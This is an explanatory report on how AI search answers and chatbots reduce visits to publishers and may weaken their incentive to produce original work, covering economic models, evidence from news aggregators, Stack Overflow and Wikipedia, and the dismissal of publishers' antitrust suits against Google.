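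The shape of the cost curve has a larger effect on the size of the result. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same squared cost in a model of creators who sell to an AI company, and describes it as a convenient stand-in for any cost that rises at an increasing rate. But if costs rose with the cube of quality, the same loss of visits would reduce quality by only 4%. If they rose more gently, with quality to the power of 1.5, quality would fall by 16%.

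The model also assumes that a publisher's rivals don't change their quality. In practice, sites compete for many of the same readers, and a site that cuts quality does not fall behind if the others cut theirs too. If equal sites split a fixed number of readers according to quality, losing 8% of visits would reduce quality by about 4% and profit by about 8%.

Other omissions lead the model to understate the loss. It counts a visit as a single payment of r, but Agarwal and Sen point out that a visit can also turn an occasional reader into a subscriber, make the publisher's name better known and help the publisher learn what its audience likes. A publisher that loses a search visit today may therefore lose several direct visits later. But it can also shift its effort towards work that a summary cannot replace, which lowers s and would change the kind of original work as well as the amount. The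 basic result that fewer visits lead to less original work is fairly secure for publishers that depend on visits for income, but the 8% is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

### When AI makes publishing cheaper

Generative AI may also lower c, the cost of producing good work. In the simple model, an 8% fall in c would cancel the 8% loss of visits and leave quality unchanged.

In *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, Krasowski (2026) models how AI affects the number of sources. Each potential creator has a piece of information of a given quality and publishes it if the expected traffic covers the fixed cost of publishing. AI draws a share of users away from websites but also reduces that cost. In the model, if AI takes 20% of users and cuts the cost by 20%, the number of sources stays the same. If it cuts the cost by more, the number rises.

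Krasowski also finds that weak AI lowers the average quality of what people read, while sufficiently capable AI raises it. Weak AI takes readers from websites without giving much in return, and cheaper publishing mainly brings in poor sources. Capable AI can combine many sources into an answer good enough to outweigh the damage. On these assumptions, readers could be better off even if fewer websites survived.

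All creators in the model face the same cost, so the worst sources disappear first. But a local newspaper that does good work may be close to failure because reporting is expensive. AI also won't reduce every cost equally. It can transcribe a council meeting and draft the article, but it is less help in persuading an official to release an unpublished repair estimate. Cheaper publishing is therefore more likely to protect the supply of explanations and summaries than that of newly discovered facts.

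### Who gains from work that publishers pay for

When a publisher improves an article, Google's answers on the subject can improve too. Let g be the extra profit that Google earns from one more unit of the publisher's quality. If a single company owned both businesses, it would choose

q = (r·a·(1 − s) + g)/c

A separate publisher leaves g out of its decision because it receives none of it. Economists call this an externality, an effect on others that the decision-maker neither pays for nor gets paid for. If Google earned as much from the diverted readers as the publisher lost, the two together would have as much reason to pay for good work as before AI answers existed. But the money would now go to a company that does not employ the reporters. Agarwal and Sen also worry that search platforms will increasingly keep readers on their own pages while leaving others to pay for producing the content.

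The size of g is uncertain. Agarwal and Sen found no measurable change in clicks on advertisements, so most of Google's gain may come from keeping users who would otherwise go to a chatbot. Users also benefit from a reporter's work when they learn from an answer why the swimming pool is closing, but the publisher's revenue and g may not fully reflect the value of that benefit.

Users may not notice the harm for some time, because generated answers can draw on work that publishers have already paid for. If a newspaper stops covering the local council, its old articles stay online and Google can keep summarising them. Coverage of new events, such as next year's council vote, would be the first to disappear, and a resident who never hears of the vote won't know that coverage is missing. Advice on pruning roses stays useful much longer, so an AI company could neglect the people who write it for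 years before its answers got worse.

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which AI companies that do not pay creators use up a resource they all depend on. A company that paid for a reporter's work would bear the whole cost, while its competitors could often use the resulting facts for free, so each company has a reason to let the others pay.

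### What a powerful buyer pays

A buyer with monopsony power pushes the price down by buying less than it otherwise would. Suppose each unit of a creator's effort is worth $10 to an AI company. The first unit costs the creator about $1 to produce, the second about $2, and so on up to about $10 for the tenth, so all ten are worth producing. But if the company must pay the same price for every unit, it has to pay $10 for each to get all ten, and it earns nothing. If it offers $5, it gets only five units but earns $5 on each, or $25 in total. No other price would earn it more, so the creator produces half as much as would be worthwhile.

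Dai and colleagues find the same halving in their model for creators whose work has little in common with anyone else's. Creators who largely repeat one another stay closer to the ideal effort, meaning the level that would be best for everyone. In a large market of near-identical creators, each still puts in about 79% of it. The ideal effort is already low in that case, because a tenth report of the same event adds little to the first, and the buyer saves little by reducing effort further. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty", meaning that original creators' effort falls further below the ideal, not that the buyer pays them a lower price.

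In this model, an AI company buys training data from creators who have no other income. The company can check the quality of what it buys and sets every price. Google's search answers differ because Google mostly pays nothing for the pages it uses. A monopsonist that needed to buy new work would not set a price of zero, because at that price nobody in the model would produce anything.

Google doesn't have to pay publishers because they already supply their pages in return for search visits. In the worked example, the publisher keeps about 92 of every 100 visits, before any change in quality, and about 42 of those still come from Google Search. If refusing AI answers means leaving Google, a publisher that objects to losing eight visits would have to give up those 42 as well.

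A right to refuse changes this calculation. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models creators who decide how good to make their work and whether to share it with a platform's AI. The quality of the AI's answers depends on the work it can use, so the platform may have to give creators part of its revenue. But the right is worth little to a creator whom the platform can easily replace. If one of twenty similar recipe sites withdraws, Google can write its overview from the other nineteen, and the site that withdrew still loses clicks.

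### Whether a dominant platform would protect its supply

A dominant search engine also has more reason than a small one to support publishers. If publishers produce less, every search engine has less to offer. An engine with 90% of searches bears most of the search industry's loss, while one with 5% bears roughly a twentieth, so the smaller engine has little reason to send publishers more visits for the sake of future content. Splitting Google's users among many search engines, each with its own AI answers, would not necessarily help publishers and could leave no search engine with much reason to support their work.

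Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, find that a search engine can have a strong interest in sustaining original work. In their model, creators compete for readers by putting effort into their work. When overviews divert those readers, creators put in less effort, and users eventually leave the search engine. Using real click data, Wu and colleagues calculate that overviews reduce the search engine's own long-term profit, and that citing sources or paying creators would raise that profit in a range of realistic scenarios. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, reaches a similar result for platforms that host creators' work. Cheap AI-generated material can distort the mix of content and reduce the platform's profit, while compensating creators can encourage more valuable human work and increase profit.

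But a search engine responds to its own losses, not to its users' losses. If answers get worse and users have no better alternative, most will stay, and the company will lose much less than they do. Google's dominance increases the share of the harm that falls on its own users, while making them less able to penalize Google by leaving.

Competition from chatbots could give users an alternative to Google, but it also makes it harder for Google to limit AI overviews to protect the future supply of content, because it may lose searches to chatbots if it shows fewer. In *AI and the Collapse of the www*, Chan (2026) examines a platform that gives too little weight to that future supply. The platform sends websites too few visits, so information that is expensive to produce may no longer earn enough to fund new work, even if every AI answer is accurate. Chan adds that visits help to show which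 sources are good. With fewer visits, conventional search gets worse, which pushes more people towards AI answers and reduces visits again.

Dai and colleagues consider what happens in the long term if an AI company cares only about immediate profit and pays all creators the same price. As the company's model improves, ordinary creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. Additional similar work is worth less to the company, so it lowers the price, and original creators may leave. The model's quality then reaches a limit, however much repetitive material the company buys. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would not be driven out if the company could recognise them and pay them more.

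For most publishers, Google's power to take their work without payment should outweigh its interest in keeping them in business. One local newspaper contributes almost nothing to Google's profit, and Google could not easily tell which article the newspaper would have published with another reporter. Google does have a reason to pay a large source that it cannot replace, and it can identify that source as a business partner, which fits its data-sharing agreement with Reddit. Google's self-interest is therefore likely to protect some valuable sources, but not the many small ones that together make up much of the web.

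### What happened with news aggregators

Publishers similarly complained that Google News, which gathers headlines and short extracts from many news sites, took their readers. Google said it helped people find articles they would otherwise have missed. Jeon (2018), in *Economics of News Aggregators*, surveyed the research and reported that the additional readers outweighed the lost ones in every empirical study.

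In the simple model, discovery raises *a*, the number of visits that each unit of quality brings. If generated answers take 8% of visits, *a* must rise by about 9% to keep the publisher's incentive unchanged. If *a* rose by more than that, summaries would lead to better work.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, studied a contract dispute in which Google stopped showing Associated Press articles on Google News for about seven weeks from December 2009. Yahoo! News kept them, so its users served as a comparison. Visits to Google News did not fall noticeably, but 28% fewer of its users went on to news sites, relative to users of Yahoo! News. Chiou and Tucker estimated the loss at about 110 million visits a month, mainly to local news sites and to nationally recognised sites with a reputation for quality. The Associated Press articles had apparently prompted people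 to read further.

A larger test came in Spain, where a new law required aggregators to pay for links and extracts and did not allow publishers to waive the fee. Google responded by closing the Spanish edition of Google News in December 2014. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) found that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at smaller outlets. It also found signs that advertising revenue fell.

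Browsing records help explain the difference between large and small outlets. According to Jeon's survey, Athey, Mobius and Pal compared Spanish Google News users with similar people who did not use it. Before the closure, the users read about 29% more articles but visited about 8.5% fewer newspaper home pages. For the 20 largest outlets, the two effects cancelled out. Smaller outlets received 26% more page views, because few of the people who found their articles through Google News would have gone to their home pages.

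German publishers could choose whether to let Google use their content without payment, and from October 2014 Google showed long extracts and images only from those that agreed. A group that included Axel Springer, one of the country's largest publishers, refused. Calzada and Gil found no significant fall in visits across the whole group, but visits to Axel Springer's own sites fell by 8%. The group gave in within two weeks of losing its extracts. This doesn't show that German publishers collectively valued the extracts, because if all of them had refused, none would have lost readers to a rival with a fuller listing.

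Jeon and Nasr (2016), in *News Aggregators and Competition among Newspapers on the Internet*, studied how an aggregator affects the quality of newspapers. Their model has two newspapers and an aggregator that links to the better article on each subject. Some readers leave the newspapers' home pages for the aggregator, but a good article can now reach the other newspaper's readers too. Newspapers respond by specialising in different subjects. If one then improves, more people use the aggregator, and the other's best articles also gain readers. Quality rises if this gain in readers is large enough relative to the loss from the home pages. They used earlier traffic studies to estimate the gain and concluded that aggregators raise quality, though they could either raise or lower newspapers' profits.

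### A full answer compared with a headline

These results depend on people clicking. In their working paper, Jeon and Nasr (2014) assume that everyone who sees a link to a high-quality article opens it. This is a reasonable simplification for a headline that leaves the reader curious, but a generated answer is meant to satisfy the reader on the results page. If nobody needs to open the article, the newspaper earns nothing through the aggregator by improving it, and so loses the incentive that raised quality in the model.

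Extracts on a Swiss news app had a milder version of this effect. Dellarocas and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments*, varied the length of the extracts and found that people were less likely to open an article when its extract was longer. But when several articles covered the same story, people were more likely to open the one with the longer extract. Each publisher therefore has a reason to offer more text than its competitors, even if all of them would receive more visits with shorter extracts. The platform adds to the problem in a model by Huang, described by Jeon, in which an aggregator chooses extracts that are too long because it ignores the visits that newspapers lose.

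The Associated Press dispute complicates this account, since Google News had carried whole articles from the agency and people still went on to other sites. However, the agency wrote short versions of stories that local newspapers covered in more detail, which gave people a reason to look further. Google also had a licence for the agency's articles. Chiou and Tucker measured visits to news sites in general, many of which had not written the text that Google displayed. An AI Overview can combine the short version with the local newspaper's extra details, leaving the reader with less to look for.

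Agarwal and Sen's experiment is the more relevant evidence. Clicks fell by 40% even counting those on the overviews' own links, so people discovering sites through the overviews did not come close to making up for the loss. The experiment could not rule out slower benefits, such as someone noticing a newspaper's name in an overview and visiting its site directly a month later, but there would have to be many such visits to outweigh the lost clicks.

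### Which kinds of work are most at risk

The incentive argument fits best where information is expensive to find but easy to state, and the publisher earns money from visits. A reporter may spend weeks establishing why a bridge closed, and an AI summary can give the reason in a sentence. A review site has to buy and run ten washing machines, but many readers only want to know which one it recommended.

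*Answering Without Referring* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that wider access to AI search reduced the use of search engines by 9.4%, and that websites in informational categories lost the most search referrals. Losses are likely to be smaller where people need the website itself, for example to book a hotel room or use a bank account. They should also be smaller for work that people enjoy reading, such as a funny column, because a summary is a poor substitute.

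Publishers may lose many visits to pages that give commodity facts, such as the number of ounces in a pound, but this may do readers very little harm. Hundreds of sites give the same figure, and it would still be available if most of them closed. The main danger is indirect, because some publishers use income from simple, popular pages to pay for expensive work. A newspaper that loses visits to its weather page, for example, may have less to spend on reporting.

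People who write for reputation or out of interest do not need to earn r, so the financial argument hardly applies to an academic's blog or a volunteer's encyclopedia article. But they may still care about being read. Krasowski treats advertising income and the satisfaction of publishing alike in his model because both grow with the audience. A generated answer that uses a volunteer's work without bringing readers or recognition could weaken this non-financial motive too, though probably less predictably than it weakens the financial one.

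The argument is weakest for organisations that want their information to spread whether or not anyone visits their sites. A washing machine manufacturer benefits when an AI summary repeats its claims, and a health department achieves its purpose when people learn where to get a vaccine. Neither has much reason to publish less. The number of pages about washing machines could therefore stay the same while independent tests become rarer and manufacturers supply more of the material that Google summarises.

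## Whether publishers are in fact producing less

The evidence is strongest for lost visits, weaker for lost income, and weakest for the claim that lost income leads to less original work. A randomised experiment shows that AI Overviews take clicks from websites. Sites that depend on advertising very probably lose income when this happens, but most of the figures come from the companies themselves. The best studies of output cover volunteers, who earn nothing from visits, and the main study of news covers large publishers that are unlikely to be the first to fail.

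### What a convincing test needs

Suppose a local newspaper stops sending a reporter to council meetings in 2025. AI answers may have taken the readers who paid for the reporter. Advertisers may also have left, or social networks may have started sending fewer people to news sites. American newspapers were cutting staff and closing long before AI Overviews existed. To separate these causes, researchers need a comparison group of publishers that faced the same advertising market and changes in social media, but few AI answers.

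They also need a measure of original work. The number of articles is a poor one, because the newspaper could replace its council coverage with twenty AI-written versions of press releases a week and its article count would go up. The number of reporters is a better measure, but a publisher can keep its reporters and give them less time for each story.

Even a well-designed study could miss a real effect, because the effect may be small. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next, which found that premium publishers' visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10% from the year before. At that rate, a publisher that gets half its visits from Google would lose 5% of its total visits. In the simple model, the quality of its work would also fall by about 5%, which ordinary changes in news and hiring could easily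 hide.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The clearest fall in output was at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free. Every post is public and dated, so researchers can count contributions week by week. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer many of the same questions.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two serve programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. Two are for university and research mathematics, a subject in which the free version of ChatGPT was still poor.

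Stack Overflow's weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, they fell by about 20,000, from 60,000 to 40,000. Relative to the comparison sites, posts were down 15% on average over the six months and 25% at the end. The true effect may be larger, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187. It had no comparison group, so the 26% includes the decline that was already under way.

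The site has shrunk much further since. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracked questions about 30 programming languages until November 2025, when programmers were asking about 80% fewer questions than the trend before ChatGPT predicted. This study also lacked a comparison site, and it projected the trend over three years, so AI's share of the fall is less certain than in the six-month study.

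### Why fewer questions need not mean less knowledge

A beginner who asks a chatbot how to remove duplicates from a list adds nothing to Stack Overflow, but little is lost if the site already has a good answer. More is lost when a programmer uses a chatbot to fix a fault that nobody has written about, because the solution stays in a private conversation where the next person with the same problem cannot find it.

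To see which kinds of questions had disappeared, Han and colleagues used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. They checked the model against questions that four people had labelled. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

Advanced questions made up a larger share of Python questions after ChatGPT's release, but their number probably fell. If Python questions fell by the same 80% as questions about all 30 languages, programmers asked about 20 for every 100 that the old trend predicted. Roughly 11 of those 20 were advanced, compared with about 15 of every 100 before ChatGPT, while basic questions fell from 33 to one. On this rough calculation, the site lost nearly all its basic questions and perhaps a quarter of its advanced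 ones. The loss of advanced questions was probably larger, because the most widely used languages lost more questions than the others, and Python is the most widely used on the site.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that the loss went beyond beginners' questions. Experts and newcomers cut their posting by similar amounts, and the votes that readers gave to posts hardly changed. If ChatGPT had mainly removed poor posts, the average vote should have risen. Their data end in May 2023, however, and the shift towards harder questions continued for years afterwards.

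A simple count of answers can also hide a change in who writes them. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped active users by what they had mostly done in the year before ChatGPT. Over the following year, habitual askers posted fewer questions and more answers. Their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and the people who had asked the questions accepted a smaller share of them. Habitual answerers posted fewer answers but had a larger share accepted. In a simple count, the askers' extra answers would offset the ones that the more successful contributors no longer wrote.

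### Wikipedia and Reddit

Stack Overflow's decline sped up well over a year before Google launched AI Overviews, so it is evidence about chatbots, not search. Wikipedia's editors may also be less sensitive to a fall in the number of readers than Stack Overflow's contributors, who need other people to ask questions before they can write answers.

In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined edits to English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. They found some short-term changes after ChatGPT's release but little evidence that generative AI had altered the long-run trends. They compared article edits with activity on Wikipedia's discussion and policy pages. AI could have affected all of these, so the comparison might miss a site-wide decline. The data also include only the first 14 months of AI Overviews.

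Lyu and colleagues looked for an effect on individual articles. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, the team found that popular new articles lost more readers after ChatGPT's release if their content was similar to what ChatGPT produced. The team found weaker evidence that people also edited these articles less.

AI-written text makes steady editing figures harder to interpret. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates, based on detection methods, that a growing share of new Wikipedia articles contains such text. The number of new articles could therefore stay steady even if people write less of the text. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors decided to block AI-generated content, which may make later figures easier to interpret.

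Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of AI search itself on contributions to Reddit, which the Stack Overflow and Wikipedia studies did not do. The 12% rise in comments after the expansion of AI Overviews came mainly from more people commenting. Smaller communities gained proportionally more, with comments rising by about 56% in the second-smallest quarter of forums and by 10% in the largest. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in the number of new posts, which are closer to original work than most replies. The result for comments is also somewhat fragile, because it would lose statistical significance if the ordinary and adult forums had drifted apart for unrelated reasons by as little as a third of their largest divergence before the expansion.

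Some creators may publish less because they object to how AI companies use their work, even if they have lost no audience. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Liu (2026) cites research by Peukert and colleagues, who found that photographers whose pictures went into an AI training dataset left their platform at a higher rate than other photographers and uploaded less.

### Output and hiring at news publishers

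The most detailed evidence on professional news comes from Zhao and Berman's *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025). They studied 30 large news sites, including those of CNN, the BBC and the New York Times, and used the 100 most visited retail sites as a comparison for changes in web design.

The Internet Archive recorded moderately fewer new addresses for articles and other text on the news sites, so the sites did not respond to AI by publishing more text. Zhao and Berman also counted the parts of each page that its code marks as an article or section. After November 2022 this count fell by 31% relative to the retail sites. A publisher can change the count by redesigning its pages without dropping any stories, so the drop may not reflect a loss of journalism. The 31% fall is also statistically borderline once Zhao and Berman allow for the number of page features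 they tested.

Job advertisements show no sign that publishers were cutting newsroom recruitment first. Advertisements of all kinds had been falling since the hiring boom after the pandemic, but those for writers, editors and similar staff fell more slowly than the rest, so their share rose. However, advertisements do not record departures. A newspaper that dismisses fifty reporters and then replaces five appears in this data as a publisher with five openings. Comparing newsroom jobs with other jobs at the same company also cannot show whether AI reduced hiring across the whole company.

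The study is also limited by its choice of publishers, because the sites closest to failure are more likely to be small specialist sites or local newspapers than the BBC. Many other sites could have closed even if recruitment at the 30 large publishers stayed steady. But a rise in closures would not by itself show that AI was responsible, since even the large sites were losing readers for other reasons. Before AI Overviews launched in May 2024, direct visits to the large sites were already falling, while their visits from search were broadly stable. After the launch, both fell.

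### What Chegg and Penske Media report

Companies can see more than outside researchers because they have their own records of visits, income and spending. Chegg and Penske Media have publicly described their losses, but both have sued Google over AI Overviews and have an interest in blaming it.

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, said in October 2025 that it would cut about 45% of its workforce. It blamed AI and reduced traffic from Google. But Chegg's chief executive had told investors in May 2023, a year before AI Overviews launched, that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. Students can take homework questions to a chatbot without using a search engine, so Chegg would probably have lost many customers even if Google had never shown an AI answer. The job cuts make it likely that Chegg is producing less, but they do not show how much of the reduction is due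 to Google.

Penske Media owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and more than twenty other titles, and employs nearly 800 people in publishing. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026), Penske says that almost all its search visits come from Google and that its click rates fell as Google showed overviews for more of the subjects it covers. It says this reduced its income from advertising, subscriptions and affiliate links, which pay a publisher when readers go on to buy something. Penske asks why any publisher would invest in new work on these terms, but its summary of the harm lists no titles it closed or reporting it gave up. The memorandum is also legal argument, not sworn evidence, and the court dismissed the case before anyone could test the claims at trial.

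For both companies, the evidence on income is stronger than the evidence on output. A site that sells advertising by the page view earns less when its traffic falls, unless it can charge more or show more advertisements. But neither company's account separates the effect of Google's answers from that of chatbots.

Chatbots could explain a good deal of the loss. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Padilla and colleagues in which people who adopted AI chatbots and similar tools made roughly 20% fewer searches, and the resulting loss of browsing fell mostly on smaller sites. Liu reports a finding by Shi and colleagues that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A publisher could therefore keep losing readers even if Google removed its AI answers. In a competition case, a court or regulator can hold Google responsible only for the part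 of the loss that its own conduct caused.

### How publishers adapt

Many publishers have tried to block AI companies' crawlers. In Zhao and Berman's sample of 30 news sites, 24 did so at some point, mostly from mid-2023. Using data from before AI Overviews launched, they compared sites that began blocking with sites that had not yet done so. The blocking sites received about 7% fewer visits over the next six weeks. The estimate was similar in three sources of traffic data, but statistically significant in only one. The paper's abstract reports a 23% loss, which its detailed results do not support.

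Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots less often mentioned the publishers that blocked them, so fewer people thought of visiting those publishers. This would be a surprisingly strong effect for 2023, when chatbots sent news sites few visitors. Publishers also chose when to block, and something else may have changed at the same time. The effect was no longer statistically clear after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no sign of it. The study gives reason to doubt that blocking protects a publisher's audience, but it is only weak evidence that blocking does lasting damage. Publishers seem wary of withdrawing from Google's answers too. Liu found that almost no sites did so in the first eleven weeks after Google let them leave without a penalty in ordinary search.

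Another response is to earn more from each remaining visit. On the news sites, advertising and ad-targeting components grew by about 50% relative to the retail sites, and interactive features such as buttons and forms grew by 68%. Higher earnings per visit can restore a publisher's incentive to do good work, but extra advertisements can drive readers away.

Subscriptions and newsletters do more to protect original work, because they bring readers back without a search and reward a publisher for articles that a summary cannot replace. But people have to discover a publisher before they subscribe, and many discover it through search. This matters less for a national newspaper that people already know by name than for a site that compares washing machines. Most of that site's readers may visit only once, when they are about to buy a machine, so it will find subscriptions much harder to sell.

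Licensing can replace lost income more directly. Penske Media says AI companies have paid publishers tens of millions of dollars for their content. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to negotiate such deals more easily than small ones, which have little bargaining power. They add that a licence fee may make up for lost advertising but does not give the publisher a direct relationship with its readers.

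The effect on original work depends on how the AI company pays. In the earlier example, a publisher with fixed costs of $90,000 ended up about $6,000 a year short. A flat licence fee of $6,000 a year would keep it publishing. But the fee would not depend on the quality of the work, so the publisher would still choose quality about 8% lower than before. To restore the lost incentive, the payment would have to rise with quality, for example by being tied to how often AI answers used the work.

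Publishers can also use AI to produce articles more cheaply. The fall in new text at the 30 large news sites suggests that these publishers have not used it to publish large amounts of extra text. Publishers could spend the savings on more reporting. For example, a newspaper that uses AI to write up football results could send its sports reporter to cover a council meeting, or it could employ one fewer reporter.

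## Why American courts have dismissed publishers' antitrust claims

Publishers have brought three antitrust suits in Washington over how Google uses their pages. Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers sued in 2023, and Chegg and Penske Media followed in 2025. All three suits went to Judge Amit Mehta, who had found in the government's case that Google unlawfully maintained its search monopoly. He dismissed the newspapers' suit on 20 March 2026 and the other two on 30 September. The claims failed because the publishers had not described a loss that American antitrust law covers, though Mehta did not doubt that AI answers could reduce their traffic and revenue.

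### What a publisher has to prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a company acting alone cannot violate it. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits.

Section 2 also applies to a company that acts alone. It covers a monopolist that shuts out rivals. It also covers a company that is trying to become a monopolist, if its conduct is anticompetitive and it is dangerously likely to succeed. The plaintiff has to name the market involved, and much depends on which one it chooses. Publishers could choose general search, online news or the supply of content to AI companies.

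Private plaintiffs also need antitrust standing. A successful plaintiff receives three times its losses, so courts do not let everyone who loses money through a violation sue. The loss must result from the harm to competition that makes the conduct unlawful. Suppose Google unlawfully kept Bing off most phones and Bing closed. Bing could sue. The agency that designed Bing's advertisements would also lose money, but a court would probably dismiss its claim because Google had not harmed competition between design agencies.

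All three suits ended on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge accepts the plaintiff's factual claims but not its legal conclusions, so a publisher has to give facts that make an agreement with Google plausible, not just state that one existed. Judges require a plausible case first because the next stage, discovery, is expensive in antitrust suits. In discovery, a plaintiff can demand the other side's internal documents. For publishers, these would probably have included any tests Google has run on how AI Overviews affect clicks.

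### The publisher opt-out in the government's case

The publishers' complaint first came before Judge Mehta as part of the government's case against Google. In his September 2025 remedies decision, he refused the government's request that Google let publishers opt out of its AI products, because he saw no connection between an opt-out and Google's payments for default placement. No publisher had testified, so he also had no first-hand evidence of the harm or of how an opt-out would help.

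The lack of evidence would be easier to fix than the missing connection between the violation and Google's use of publishers' content. Publishers could testify in a later case, and the randomised experiment on lost clicks, which came after the ruling, would support them. A court also has to fit an antitrust remedy to the violation. A publisher can argue that the default payments helped make Google unavoidable, and that Google can take content on its own terms only because it is unavoidable, but Mehta did not think this chain of causes was enough.

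Both sides have appealed, but the reported disputes are about other matters. The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states want a ban on payments for default placement (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google is contesting the monopoly ruling itself, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

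The appeal could still affect publishers indirectly. Their lawyers rely on the finding that Google holds an unlawful monopoly in search. If the appeals court overturned that finding, publishers would have to prove much more themselves.

### Whether publishers belong to the search market

The newspapers' suit covered much more than AI. They accused Google of monopolising general search through a "monopoly broth" of conduct that included the default agreements, several acquisitions and the free use of news. Google's first argument against this claim, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), was that the newspapers lacked antitrust standing. Mehta agreed and explained why in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*.

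The newspapers first argued that they were suppliers to the search market because they provided content for Google's index in return for traffic. With more competition, they said, they could have bargained with other search engines for better terms. Google replied that the newspapers had not suffered their losses in the search market.

A supplier's right to sue under antitrust law depends on where competition was harmed. If the cheesemakers in a region agree to pay less for milk, a dairy farmer can sue them, because they have restrained competition in the market where the farmer sells. If one cheesemaker instead makes unlawful deals with supermarkets and drives the others out of business, the farmer has fewer buyers and may well get a lower price, but courts usually consider this loss too indirect to support a claim.

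Mehta concluded that the newspapers' losses arose outside the search market, even if Google's violation caused them. The newspapers had defined that market as a service for people looking for information, and the harm to competition they described was mostly harm to rival search engines and their users. The newspapers themselves had lost profits and licence fees as publishers of news.

This is a fair reading of the complaint, but it leaves out that a supplier with only one important buyer has little bargaining power, whatever the reason there is only one. The newspapers could have defined a market in which Google buys content and publishers sell it. They did call Google a purchaser of news, but as part of a claim about online news, which failed for a different reason.

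The newspapers also argued that they were Google's customers because they bought search traffic with their content. Mehta pointed out that traffic could not be both what they bought and the payment they received for their content. They had also described no actual purchase, only publishers leaving their pages open in the hope that readers would click. They had called themselves "unwitting suppliers", which is hard to reconcile with having made a deal.

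### Google's alleged share of online news

The newspapers also claimed that Google was monopolising online news. They put its share of that market at 66%, based on visits between March 2023 and March 2024 to what they called the top 215 news sites. Google's search engine, its chatbot and YouTube together received 767.8 billion visits.

The list of news sites also included Facebook, Instagram and Wikipedia, and the figures counted every visit to them, whatever its purpose. Someone who opened YouTube to watch an old music video counted as a reader of news, as did someone who typed "Amazon" into Google to reach the shop. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The figures also seemed to leave out visits through apps, and therefore many people who read the *New York Times* or watch CNN on a phone.

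The newspapers replied that Google's lead was so large that it would still dominate after any correction, but that is not obvious. If every visit to the other sites was for news, but only one in twenty visits to Google and YouTube was, Google's share would be about 9%. Under the same assumption about the other sites, Google's share would reach half only if about half the visits to Google and YouTube were for news. Some visits to the other sites were not for news, so Google's true share could be higher than these calculations suggest, but the newspapers had given the court no way to estimate it.

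Even a large market share would not have proved monopoly power, which a company has only if new competitors cannot easily enter the market and win its customers. The newspapers had conceded that it was relatively easy to start an online news site, and had counted 215 major ones. Mehta did not decide whether online news is a proper antitrust market, so a later plaintiff could try again with better figures.

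The newspapers also challenged Google's purchases of Android in 2005, YouTube in 2006 and DeepMind, an AI company, in 2014. They argued that the danger became clear only when Google launched its AI products in 2023. The time limit for seeking damages is four years, and Mehta held that adding AI features to Android or YouTube did not restart it. He said the acquisitions might well have been anticompetitive, but the newspapers were 10 to 20 years late.

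### The tying claims

To prove tying, a plaintiff must show that two products are separate, like a printer and its ink, and that the seller forces customers to take both.

The newspapers alleged that Google tied search traffic to news content, because publishers could get the traffic only by letting Google republish their work and train AI on it. But the newspapers supplied the news content, and if anyone bought it, Google did. Mehta saw a single exchange in which Google demanded content in return for traffic. He wrote that courts have usually regarded such a demand as hard bargaining and have never condemned it automatically.

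The newspapers argued instead in a later brief that Google tied AI Overviews to its search engine. Google answered that AI Overviews are part of the search engine. To decide whether two items are separate products, courts ask whether enough customers want them separately to make selling them that way efficient. Mehta found it hard to imagine people wanting one type of search result apart from the rest of the page. He reasoned that if AI Overviews were a separate product, every other kind of result Google shows might be one too.

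The judge thought the newspapers probably meant the Gemini chatbot, and he accepted that it could be a separate product. But the newspapers did not buy Gemini's answers and received no traffic from them. They said Gemini took their readers, which may be a harm but is not a forced purchase.

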